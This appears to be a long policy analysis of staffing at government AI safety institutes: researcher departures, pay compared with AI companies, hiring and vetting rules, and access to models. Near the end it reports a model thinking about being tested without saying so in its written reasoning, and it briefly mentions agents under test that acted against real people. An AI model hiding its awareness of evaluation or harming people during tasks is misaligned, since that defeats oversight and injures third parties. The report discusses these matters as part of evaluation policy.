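The results on inventors also suggest that the institute lost more than the field did. When an inventor dies, the experience the team had built up together is gone. Irving, Pfau and Holness-Tofts moved together and presumably kept theirs, so alignment research as a whole may have lost very little, or gained, given how much money they now have. UK AISI lost that shared experience, but the loss was probably smaller than it would have been later, since Irving had been there for only about two years.

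How much this matters to the government depends on what the departing staff worked on. Irving wrote that UK AISI's work is sometimes good because it happens inside government, and sometimes because the institute is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Alignment theory is mostly of the second kind. A non-profit can do it about as well, and the government can read the results for free. Losing the people who test models before release would be worse, because their work depends on cooperation between the companies and the state, which a new non-profit couldn't easily reproduce.

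Resolution is also competing for the same recruits, and its founders admit that this may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers. It has already recruited a group that works on the mathematical theory of AI agents. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the group said it was excited to join so many researchers who share its love of theory, so here the recruitment effect benefits Resolution instead of UK AISI. However, Resolution doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, so UK AISI should find it easier to compete for junior researchers, if it still has enough senior ones to train them.

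The surge of newcomers that follows a star's death is unlikely here, because Irving hasn't left the field and now has more money and a larger platform. If outsiders hesitate to challenge a leading figure, they have at least as much reason to hesitate now. Other approaches might get more room within UK AISI, where the next research director will be free to change the agenda, but studies of university subfields can't show whether that will happen.

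Resolution's founders put more weight on sharing a building than the economists' results justify. They argue that science moves fastest when very talented people work in the same place and talk regularly, and that organisations that swap ideas every six months will have few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. Yet their main example is the earlier cooperation between Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team, which were separate organisations, and some of Resolution's researchers will work remotely from London and Melbourne.

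The founders could still be right. The main reason they give for putting everyone in one organisation is that people who wouldn't otherwise have met will start projects together. Studies of deaths and dismissals measure only how losing someone affects existing colleagues, so they can't measure the projects that would have started if two strangers had met.

### What it is too early to measure

Azoulay and colleagues needed at least three years of papers after each death, and the loss among inventors was still there after eight. By that standard, we won't have a useful estimate for UK AISI before the middle of 2029. The early figures don't help much. The institute's blog had 23 posts in the four and a half months before Resolution's launch and 18 in the same length of time after it. The drop could be chance or a summer lull, and several of the later posts must describe work that began while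 Irving was there. Staff also had to deal with a serious incident in which agents under test took action against real people and organisations. The alignment researchers often posted their work elsewhere, too.

Even in 2029 it will be hard to separate the effects of Irving's departure from those of other changes at the institute. Leung gave up her full-time post at the end of September, as the Cabinet Office announced. Gal has also left, the institute has had a change of director, and its budget has grown. Economists find sudden deaths useful because their timing is accidental, but Irving chose when to leave.

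Some evidence will come sooner. Comparing the author lists of the alignment team's papers from 2025 and 2027 would show who stayed. Joint papers by UK AISI and Resolution would show that the old collaborations had continued after the move. The Alignment Project is another test, because it has lost the person who ran its operations. The government said in February, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, that the project would open a second round of grants. If the institute chooses good projects in that round and supports them well, the programme didn't depend on Holness-Tofts and Irving.

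## Pay: what governments can offer and what staff give up

Almost anyone who can do original research on frontier models could earn more at a company that builds them. The size of the gap depends partly on government pay rules, which differ a good deal between London, Washington and Brussels.

### How each government sets pay

UK AISI pays its technical staff a base salary in line with civil service grades, plus a "technical talent allowance". According to AISI, the term is civil service jargon for an ordinary part of the pay packet, which staff can spend as they like. In September 2026 the institute was looking for people to attack the safeguards that companies build into their models. The advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, offered these salaries:

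| Level | Base | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up nearly half of the top salary. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, so at level 7 it is worth about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full salary. The institute can offer a senior researcher nearly twice the base salary for the grade without paying pension contributions on the extra. The AI Security Institute's July advertisement for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* had the same five levels, so the scale covers engineers as well as scientists.

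CAISI's pay has a fixed ceiling. Its parent agency, NIST, groups the federal government's ordinary grades into five broad bands and links pay to performance. NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026) lists band IV for scientists and engineers in the Washington area at $121,785 to $187,093, and band V at $169,279 to $197,200. FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* shows that CAISI advertised for a "member of technical staff" in February at $121,785 to $197,200, the full range of the two bands.

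The $197,200 ceiling is a general federal pay limit, not one specific to AI. Federal rules generally cap ordinary civil servants' salaries at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees, and the Federal Register (2026) gives the same figure for that level. The ceiling also applies to staff at the centre's San Francisco office, who work near companies that would like to hire them.

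Managers have a few ways to offer more. *$25,000 bonuses for top-performing feds?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in September the government's human resources agency made it easier to award $25,000 bonuses, but also limited how many staff can receive the top performance ratings. NIST can also hire outside experts for a suggested maximum of about $484 a day, though its *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) allows a higher rate to match a documented private salary. These rules currently matter mostly for keeping staff, because none of the centre's teams was hiring when NIST updated its *Careers at CAISSI* page on 30 September 2026.

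The EU AI Office has the least flexibility on pay. In July 2026 it invited technology specialists to apply for contract jobs in "function group IV", the highest of four groups. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 openings expected in 2027, including posts for lawyers and paralegals, if the budget allows. Years of experience determine a recruit's starting grade, which is usually 13 for less than 5 years, 14 for 5 to 17 years and 16 for more, according to the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025). These grades start at about €53,400, €60,400 and €77,300 a year, at the rates in *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, an EU agency for fusion research. So a researcher with six years at a frontier AI company would start on the same grade as someone with sixteen years in an ordinary IT department.

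EU staff pay a light EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes these salaries better than they look. At AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, a new grade 13 recruit keeps about 87% of basic pay, and more with the allowance for moving abroad. Family allowances can raise pay more than experience does. *The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives example salaries for the AI Office's 2024 recruitment round. In these examples, three extra years of experience raised monthly take-home pay from about €4,180 to €4,670, and two small children raised it to €6,170.

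### What companies and non-profits pay

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compared base pay for senior technical roles at two of these institutes with pay at AI companies and at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The last two columns here compare the top of each range with the bottom and top of the companies' range.

| Employer | Base pay | Top rate against $241,000 | Top rate against $422,000 |
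|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–$109,000 | 55% below | 74% below |
| UK AISI | $126,000–$175,000 | 27% below | 59% below |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 | 41% above | 19% below |
| AI companies' European offices | $241,000–$422,000 | – | – |

The company figures are rougher because they come from salaries that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported to two websites, mostly for jobs in London, Dublin and Munich. Some roles pay more than $724,000. METR is based in California, which probably explains part of its lead in pay over London. The figure for UK AISI now looks slightly low. At about $1.35 to the pound, the £145,000 in this year's advertisements is $196,000, which would put the institute 19% below the companies' low end and 54% below their high end. CAISI's maximum salary is almost the same, but its staff could join the companies' American offices, which usually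 pay more than the European ones.

The gap is wider for people who don't write code. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, policy jobs at UK AISI pay $49,000 to $74,000, compared with roughly $199,000 to $290,000 in the companies' European offices. An institute also needs these people, to negotiate with the companies and explain the results to ministers, but the technical allowance doesn't raise their pay.

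None of these figures includes equity (shares or options to buy shares), which now makes up most of the difference in pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026. At the offer price, its 5,300 employees held options and restricted stock worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million per employee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026).

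That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. It counts options at the full share price, without subtracting what holders must pay to exercise them. It is also raised by at least 400 early hires who hold $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). But the restricted stock alone, which holders don't have to buy, still averages about $16 million per employee.

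Most of this wealth comes from joining before the company's value rose sharply, so a new recruit can't expect the same. The company's current spending on staff is a better guide to what the job is worth per year. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $107,000 per employee per month. Of this, $1.1 billion was stock, according to a Chinese report on the same filing, *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). That works out at about $830,000 a year in stock per employee and $450,000 for everything else, including benefits and payroll taxes.

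### When a researcher should accept

An economist would say that a researcher with two offers takes the government job if

w_g + v ≥ w_c

Here w_g is the government salary and w_c is what the company would pay. v is the yearly pay the person would give up for what the institute offers and the company doesn't, such as a public mission, access to several companies' models and freedom to publish. v differs from person to person, and it can be negative for someone who would miss the company's computers and colleagues.

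For someone who would be on UK AISI's top rate of $175,000, a company offer of $241,000 means v has to be at least $66,000, or 27% of the company salary. An offer of $422,000 raises the minimum to $247,000, or 59%. At the EU AI Office's top rate, the same two offers require a v of at least $132,000 and $313,000. Adding Anthropic's average of $830,000 in stock to the higher offer raises the minimum v for the person at UK AISI to nearly $1.1 million a year, or 86% of the company's package. European recruits may well get less stock than the average employee, but even half as much would put the minimum at about $660,000.

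Even so, some senior people seem to accept, since UK AISI's advertisements mention colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. One reason is that v depends on how much money someone already has. An extra $250,000 matters much less to someone with $16 million in shares than to someone with a mortgage, and the wealthier person might happily give it up for more interesting or useful work. So the stock market flotation could help the institutes once employees can sell their shares. But employees who leave before receiving all the stock they were promised lose the rest, which the flotation has made more valuable.

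Hiring wealthy people from AI companies creates another problem, because an institute can't easily let them test a company whose shares they own. NIST warns applicants that CAISI's staff must file a confidential financial disclosure every year, and the AI Office's posts also have conflict-of-interest rules. A recruit might have to sell shares at a bad time or stay out of the most important work.

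Non-profits may be harder for government institutes to compete with than the companies are, because they offer a mission-driven researcher much of v along with a higher salary. METR's top rate is $165,000 above UK AISI's, so for someone choosing between the two, the things that only a government offers, mainly influence on policy and access to secret information, would have to be worth that much. Most people who study model behaviour for its own sake have little use for either. The founders of Resolution who left UK AISI chose a non-profit, although their reasons seem to have had more to do with the research than with pay.

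Institutes also lose people to each other. By September 2025, at least two members of the EU AI Office had moved to UK AISI that year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. London's higher salaries probably contributed, and Brussels's slow procedures may have too. Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way, from UK AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, despite its lower pay scale, perhaps for the chance to work for a body with legal powers.

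### How much will scientists give up?

The economist Scott Stern measured one part of v in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by testing whether scientists accept lower salaries from companies that let them publish. Comparing the salaries of different scientists doesn't work, because the best scientists get better offers of every kind. Suppose that one biologist is offered $80,000 by a company that allows publication and $100,000 by one that doesn't, and a stronger biologist is offered $120,000 and $150,000. Each is offered 20% less by the company that allows publication. But someone who saw only the weaker biologist's $100,000 job and the stronger one's $120,000 job would conclude that companies pay extra to scientists who publish.

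Stern therefore surveyed biologists about all the offers they had received and compared offers made to the same person. In simplified form, he estimated

ln(w_ij) = a_i + βS_j + e_ij

where w_ij is the salary that employer j offered to scientist i, S_j is 1 if the employer allows publication and 0 if it doesn't, and e_ij is everything else that affects the offer. The term a_i is different for each scientist, so it absorbs ability and anything else that raises all of a person's offers. β then shows how much less the open employers pay. Stern's answer was about a quarter less.

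If AI researchers are like these biologists, freedom to publish would nearly make up for the 27% gap between UK AISI's top rate and the companies' low end. It would cover less than half of the 59% gap at the high end, and it would be small compared with the equity. A public mission is also worth something, but Stern's data can't be used to estimate how much. His sample was also small, and it came from a time when a biologist who turned down the higher offer lost thousands of dollars a year rather than hundreds of thousands. People willing to give up a quarter of a normal salary might well refuse to give up a quarter of a million dollars, though they might give up more if they are rich enough.

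Later surveys have complicated this picture. *A Taste for Science?* (2010), by Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann, surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering and found that those who wanted to work in industry cared less about publishing and independence, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who wanted an academic career. This makes it harder for institutes to hire from companies, since the people already there presumably chose them partly for the salary and resources.

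In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), the same two researchers asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that didn't allow publication. Their answers ranged from little or nothing to a large premium. The choices were hypothetical, so the candidates may have overstated how much they valued publishing.

This variation helps a small institute because it doesn't need the average researcher to accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world could do the senior work and that 5% of them have a v above 59% of their company pay. Those 50 people would be enough to lead every team at UK AISI, but not the teams at every government's institute. Rising share prices also shrink the group.

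### Does better pay attract less committed people?

The acceptance condition suggests that higher pay can bring in more committed staff, although some people worry that it will fill an institute with staff who care only about money. For example, one candidate could earn $250,000 at a company and has a v of $60,000, while another could earn $180,000 and has a v of $10,000. If the institute offers $175,000, the first declines, because the salary plus v is only $235,000, and the second accepts. If it offers $200,000, both accept. The lower salary therefore keeps out the candidate who is more committed and whom companies value more.

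How real applicants respond to higher pay depends on how motivation and ability are related. Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested this response in *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), during a Mexican government drive to recruit community development workers for poor areas. They randomly chose which recruitment sites would advertise a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos and which would advertise 3,750. The higher wage attracted applicants who did better on tests of intelligence and personality and were no less inclined towards public service. They also randomised the job offers, and people accepted more often at the higher wage. They estimated an elasticity of labour supply of about 2, so 1% more pay brings in about 2% more people.

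Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee studied career prospects instead of wages in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020). Zambia was recruiting health workers for a new post in rural areas. In some randomly chosen districts, the posters emphasised the chance of promotion, and in the others they emphasised service to the community. The career posters attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but the difference was only among the weaker candidates, whom the government didn't hire. The strongest applicants were just as public-spirited as those in the other districts, and once hired they visited more households. Child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%.

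So the fear of attracting the wrong people has little support, provided that the institute selects carefully. But neither experiment involved an employer competing with companies that pay several times as much, and an elasticity from rural Mexico is a poor guide to how many machine learning researchers a 10% raise would bring to London.

### When US financial regulators left the federal pay scale

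American financial regulators had a similar problem, since banks and law firms could outbid them for staff. After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1989 that let the federal bank regulators set their own pay. Congress also told them to keep pay comparable across agencies so that they wouldn't poach each other's staff.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, stayed on the ordinary government pay scale. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave the SEC the same freedom over pay in January 2002, and that summer it authorised $102.7 million for higher pay, roughly $33,000 for each employee.

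Turnover fell after the raise, but the technology bubble had burst by then and Wall Street was hiring less, so the raise can't be credited with the whole decline. It also didn't solve the SEC's recruitment problem. In 2003 Congress had to pass another law so that the agency could hire accountants and examiners without the usual federal competition.

Better pay didn't guarantee better work either. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite detailed complaints, partly because it had given the case to inexperienced staff. The Office of Thrift Supervision had been free to set its own pay since 1989, and it supervised Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail. Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis. These cases suggest that an institute can pay well and still give hard problems to people who can't solve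 them. They don't show that the raises were a mistake, since the agencies might have done worse without them.

Congress could let CAISI pay staff who examine AI models more than the ceiling for other civil servants, as American law already allows for bank examiners. But bank regulators mostly pay their staff from fees they charge banks. CAISI has no such income, and companies that cooperate voluntarily might stop if it charged them.

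### The case against special pay

Cost is the weakest objection to moderate raises. Giving each of 100 technical staff another £50,000 would cost £5 million a year before payroll taxes, which is little compared with the extra £120 million that UK AISI received in October. Matching Anthropic's average spending per employee would cost about £95 million a year, and no finance ministry would agree to that.

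Fairness is a more serious concern. Another civil servant on the same £74,605 base as a level 7 researcher earns about half as much in total, and may manage more people. The government also needs skilled staff in its hospitals, tax offices and cyber defence agencies, and some of them would be tempted to move.

Resentment can also harm the work. In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani randomly varied pay among Indian factory workers. Attendance fell by 18 percentage points when colleagues earned different amounts for no visible reason, but hardly changed when workers could see that the better paid produced more. An institute that pays some people double should therefore explain what the allowance rewards, though research output is harder to measure than factory output.

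The last objection is that companies can top any bid, and a government would indeed lose a bidding war for one famous researcher. But companies don't rewrite their pay scales whenever a small institute raises a salary by £20,000, and the raise only has to persuade people who were already close to accepting. It would help most in recruiting mid-career researchers, whose company offers are nearer the low end of the range. For the most sought-after people, a government would do better to spend the money on whatever raises v, such as computing power.

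## Hiring rules, speed and security clearance

Better pay only helps if the offer arrives while the candidate is still available. A company can call a good researcher and offer them a job the same day, but governments usually can't, because the law requires them to fill most posts through open competition. How much this slows an institute down depends on the exceptions it can use.

### An ordinary British competition

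When an engineer at an AI company applies for a job in an ordinary British department, section 10 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires the department to fill it "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this duty, and its *Recruitment Principles 2018* sets out the procedure.

The department first forms a panel of at least two people, whose chair approves the selection criteria, pay and timetable. It then advertises the job publicly. The panel assesses every applicant against the same criteria and ranks those who are good enough. The department must offer the job to the top-ranked applicant. If that person declines, it can work down the list or end the recruitment.

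Some of the rules are awkward for a department competing with AI companies for staff. If the engineer's current employer offers a large raise, the department needs the regulator's approval to offer more than 20% above the advertised salary. If the chief scientist wants to meet the engineer to talk about the research, the department must give everyone else on the shortlist the same opportunity.

The National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) put the average time to hire at 100 calendar days from the advertisement. Departments can't safely skip fair and open competition to save time. In 2017 an appeal tribunal ruled that the contracts of prison teachers hired without it were void, according to Old Square Chambers' *Civil Service Employment contracts void* (2017).

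### Class approvals at UK AISI

Section 12 of the same act allows exceptions justified by the needs of the civil service. UK AISI relies mainly on Exception 1, which permits temporary appointments of up to two years when the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. Departments can often use it without seeking approval. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request shows that the department hired five technical staff for the institute by exception in about six weeks in the summer of 2024.

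However, a department needs the regulator's prior approval to make an exception for a director-level post (Pay Band 2) or for any post that pays at least the minimum director's salary. That minimum was £88,000 in 2018 and has risen since. The institute's technical allowance raises experienced engineers' pay above it, so a rule aimed at senior officials also covers engineers who may manage nobody. Without a special arrangement, the institute would have had to make a separate case for each of them.

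UK AISI took this problem to the regulator in 2024. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the solution, called a class approval, which works like this:

1. The department explains why open competition won't work. Here, it argued that the institute had to start quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.
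2. The regulator approves a fixed number of appointments to certain kinds of role, before anyone knows who will fill them.
3. The institute hires within agreed conditions, which include several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. The institute reports its appointments, and the regulator publishes the names, job titles and contract lengths of those at or above the Pay Band 2 threshold.
5. If the reporting and monitoring go well, the regulator can raise the number, as it did for UK AISI.

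The engineer now sends a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and has two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. The institute doesn't have to rank all the applicants before making an offer.

The regulator writes that people in this field normally go from application to first day in one week. It is hard to believe that this is typical, since British employees usually have to give at least a month's notice. A week from application to offer is more plausible, though even that would be difficult for UK AISI, given its many interviews. The regulator does not say how long the institute takes.

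The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 people at UK AISI for April to September 2025, all on 24-month appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, a chief information security officer, and several research and software engineers. The other 18 people listed, from other programmes, were all on secondment. The true number at UK AISI is probably higher, because the list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name is confidential.

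Exceptions are fairly common. Departments used them for 4,498 of 60,544 appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report (2025). But the Commission issued only ten class approvals that year.

It isn't clear how much class approvals sped up the institute's growth. In January 2024 it was still advertising research posts on Civil Service Jobs, the government's ordinary recruitment site, according to WiredGov. Its technical staff grew at roughly the same pace before and after the approvals began, though without them growth might have slowed as the institute looked for more senior and expensive people. The approvals also seem to have done little for policy staff. DSIT's *Strategy Lead*, an advertisement for a non-technical post at the institute, lists standard civil service "behaviours" for assessment, such as "Seeing the Big Picture".

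### Direct hire at CAISI

In ordinary competitive hiring for US federal jobs, officials rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip these steps for occupations in which it can't find enough qualified people. NIST used it to recruit a member of technical staff for CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, citing "a severe shortage of candidates".

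The engineer submits a résumé of no more than two pages and can answer four written questions, which nobody scores. Human resources staff check that the résumé shows at least a year of relevant experience at the right level and four general competencies, including customer service. A degree can't substitute for the experience. Everyone who meets the minimum goes to the hiring manager, who can choose any of them but must give priority to well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs.

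NIST's advertisement mentions no technical test, although the manager presumably holds interviews, and it doesn't state how long any step takes. The appointment can last up to four years without another competition, twice as long as Exception 1 allows. But the engineer may have to serve a trial year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest".

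Direct hire can speed up recruitment only when there are vacancies, and the centre had none in September 2026. In December 2025 CAISI also offered to work with people as guest researchers or through collaborations with non-profits, which would give it access to some expertise without new federal posts.

### Contract staff at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office hires most of its technical specialists as contract agents, who work on fixed-term contracts and don't have to pass the long competitions for permanent EU officials. Departments usually recruit contract agents through a standing database at the EU's personnel selection office. Candidates register and wait for a department to pick their profile. They then take computer-based tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, and the department interviews those who pass. Successful candidates also need a medical examination before starting.

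General reasoning tests probably help a large administration compare thousands of applicants for many kinds of jobs. They seem less useful for choosing between two experienced engineers, who could show the office their code instead.

An engineer who answered the AI Office's July call for specialists would wait at least five months to start, because the posts weren't due to open until 2027. That is longer than the British average for an ordinary hiring competition, although the call may have been meant to build a list of candidates rather than fill posts quickly.

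### Nationality and clearance

UK AISI has a clear advantage in whom it can hire. It says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

A 1976 executive order reserves most US federal jobs for citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions. Contract agents at the EU AI Office normally have to be citizens of an EU country and know two EU languages. So an Indian engineer could take either a technical or a policy job at UK AISI, but would usually be ineligible for jobs at CAISI or the EU AI Office. A Chinese engineer who had just arrived in London could take only the technical job at UK AISI. These rules matter a lot because many people in the field work outside the country they were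 born in.

Some UK AISI roles also require security vetting. The level varies by post and is stated in the job advertisement. The residence periods in this table come from AISI, and the access rights come from the British government's general vetting system. The last column is a rough guide based on what each level permits.

| Level | Recent UK residence usually needed | Access | Likely research |
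|---|---|---|---|
| No national security vetting | none | unclassified material | alignment, evaluation methods, most tests of safeguards |
| Counter Terrorism Check | 2 years or more | sites and information that could help terrorists, but not secret documents | work at sensitive sites |
| Security Clearance | 2 years or more | regular access to SECRET material | tests of cyber, chemical or biological risks that draw on classified threat information |
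| Developed Vetting | 10 years or more | regular access to TOP SECRET material | close work with the intelligence agencies |

The residence rules fit badly with Exception 1. An American who moves to London for a two-year appointment can start unclassified research straight away, but usually becomes eligible for Security Clearance only as the appointment ends. Almost no one recruited from abroad can get Developed Vetting. The institute can hire people who already live in Britain, including many at Google DeepMind, or leave the classified parts of a project to colleagues who have clearance. Both options leave fewer people to do research that uses secret information, which is the research a non-profit would find hardest to do instead.

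CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, so some of its engineers may not need a clearance. The advertisement for the Frontier Assessment post requires a drug test but doesn't mention a clearance.

### What open competition protects

Open competition is meant to find the best person, give everyone a chance to apply and stop officials from handing out jobs to friends. A slow process can defeat the first of these aims. Imagine that 20 strong engineers apply and that half of those still available accept another job every 30 days. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

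After 7 days: 20 × 0.5^(7/30) ≈ 17 still available

After 28 days: 20 × 0.5^(28/30) ≈ 10

After 100 days: 20 × 0.5^(100/30) ≈ 2

A panel that perfectly ranks the last two candidates still available will probably make a worse hire than a less careful process that chooses from ten. However, the people who most want to work for an institute will wait, so speed probably matters most for mid-career engineers with several offers.

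Equal access suffers more. UK AISI still advertises publicly, but it has no legal duty to do so when it hires under an exception. The regulator accepts complaints only about competitions, so rejected applicants have no independent body to complain to. If staff mostly approach people they already know, they may miss good researchers from less familiar places. But ordinary competitions are less open in practice than on paper. In 2024–25, 74% of the people appointed through senior competitions chaired by the regulator's commissioners were already civil servants, whereas exceptions have brought UK AISI many people from outside government.

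Hiring by exception has already raised concerns about patronage. In the summer when the science department was hiring the institute's engineers by exception, it also appointed a director general that way. The Institute for Government's *Civil service recruitment* discusses this as one of two senior appointments under the heading of politically active or aligned recruits. Public interest in such cases led the regulator to review the exceptions that departments had approved for themselves. It was largely satisfied, but found that departments had occasionally failed to justify an appointment or its length, and that some had no central system for tracking appointments by exception. By March 2026, 52% of departments had fully adopted the review's recommendations, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026).

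An AI safety institute probably faces less risk from hiring a minister's friends than from hiring people with close ties to the companies it tests. Technical interviews show whether candidates can do the work, but not whether they would be reluctant to embarrass a former employer. The published lists help because journalists and MPs can look up where the people on them used to work, but the lists cover only the better-paid staff.

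CAISI's version of direct hire has fewer safeguards of this kind. Managers don't have to justify their choice with a ranking, and a political appointee could have a say in who stays through the certificate at the end of the trial year.

The British arrangement seems the better compromise. It drops the ranking and the right to complain but keeps difficult technical tests and an outside regulator that can refuse to renew the approval. Its main drawback is for recruits. Departments can make Exception 1 appointments permanent only in the most junior grades, so an engineer who joined UK AISI without a competition generally has to win one to stay, unless the regulator agrees to an extension.

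## Access to models, computing power and company information

What an institute's engineers can study depends largely on what AI companies are willing to show them. Anyone can pay to use a released model, but governments also want to know about unreleased models and about what a model could do with its safeguards removed. There are roughly six levels of access, and each lets researchers answer new questions.

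| Level | What the evaluator gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | the released product with all its safeguards | What can an ordinary user get the model to do? |
| Pre-release version | an unfinished copy, called a checkpoint | Is there a danger the company can still fix before launch? |
| Safeguards removed | the model without its filters, or without the training that makes it refuse | What could someone do with it after getting past the safeguards? |
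| Reasoning | the text the model writes while working towards an answer | Did it plan to cheat? |
| Weights and internals | the model's parameters and the activity inside it | Did it recognise the test without writing so? |
| Company records | training details, logs of internal use, incident reports | Are the company's claims about safety true? |

An evaluator can have model access, computing power or company information without having the other two. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, even if the developer reveals nothing about the model's training.

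Testing a model through its public interface can give a badly misleading picture of its abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 is for a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 is for everyone, and has classifiers, programs that detect and block requests about subjects such as hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the models, reports that Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. An older model, Opus 4.8, earned 40%. When Fable 5 was tested, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and in Anthropic's apps a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. An outsider testing Fable 5's hacking skills through the app would therefore mostly have measured the older model.

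Ordinary benchmarks had the same problem on a smaller scale. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Flagged requests sent through the API got no answer, so testers had to decide whether to count them as failures.

Deeper levels of access matter because a model may behave well only when it notices a test. Anthropic measured activity inside Mythos 5 and found that the model thought about being tested or graded at significant rates and did not always mention this in its written reasoning. Someone who could read only that reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

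Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels and think the top two aren't yet feasible.

### What each institute can obtain in December 2026

UK AISI has had some of the deepest access of any government body, without a legal right to it. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, and data about its classifiers. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

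The institute's arrangement with Google DeepMind goes beyond testing. In December 2025, the two announced a research agreement that, according to AISI, expands an existing partnership. DeepMind said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that they would publish together. One of the topics is how to monitor a model's reasoning, which outsiders can't study properly if a company shows them only a summary of it.

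These arrangements failed for a few weeks in autumn 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI first, although similar American organisations had it, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models, and reports suggested that the institute wouldn't get those either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back until US agencies had reviewed them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

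On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, it was 40 days. The reversal lets American companies share models with Britain without annoying their own government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but it doesn't oblige them to.

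CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 to get access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the best models up to 30 days before release. The order doesn't require licensing, but that month the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), by July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models.

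The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so it is hard to tell how much of the new access goes to CAISI's researchers and how much to other agencies. A 30-day window would be useful to the researchers only if they can spend it running their own tests.

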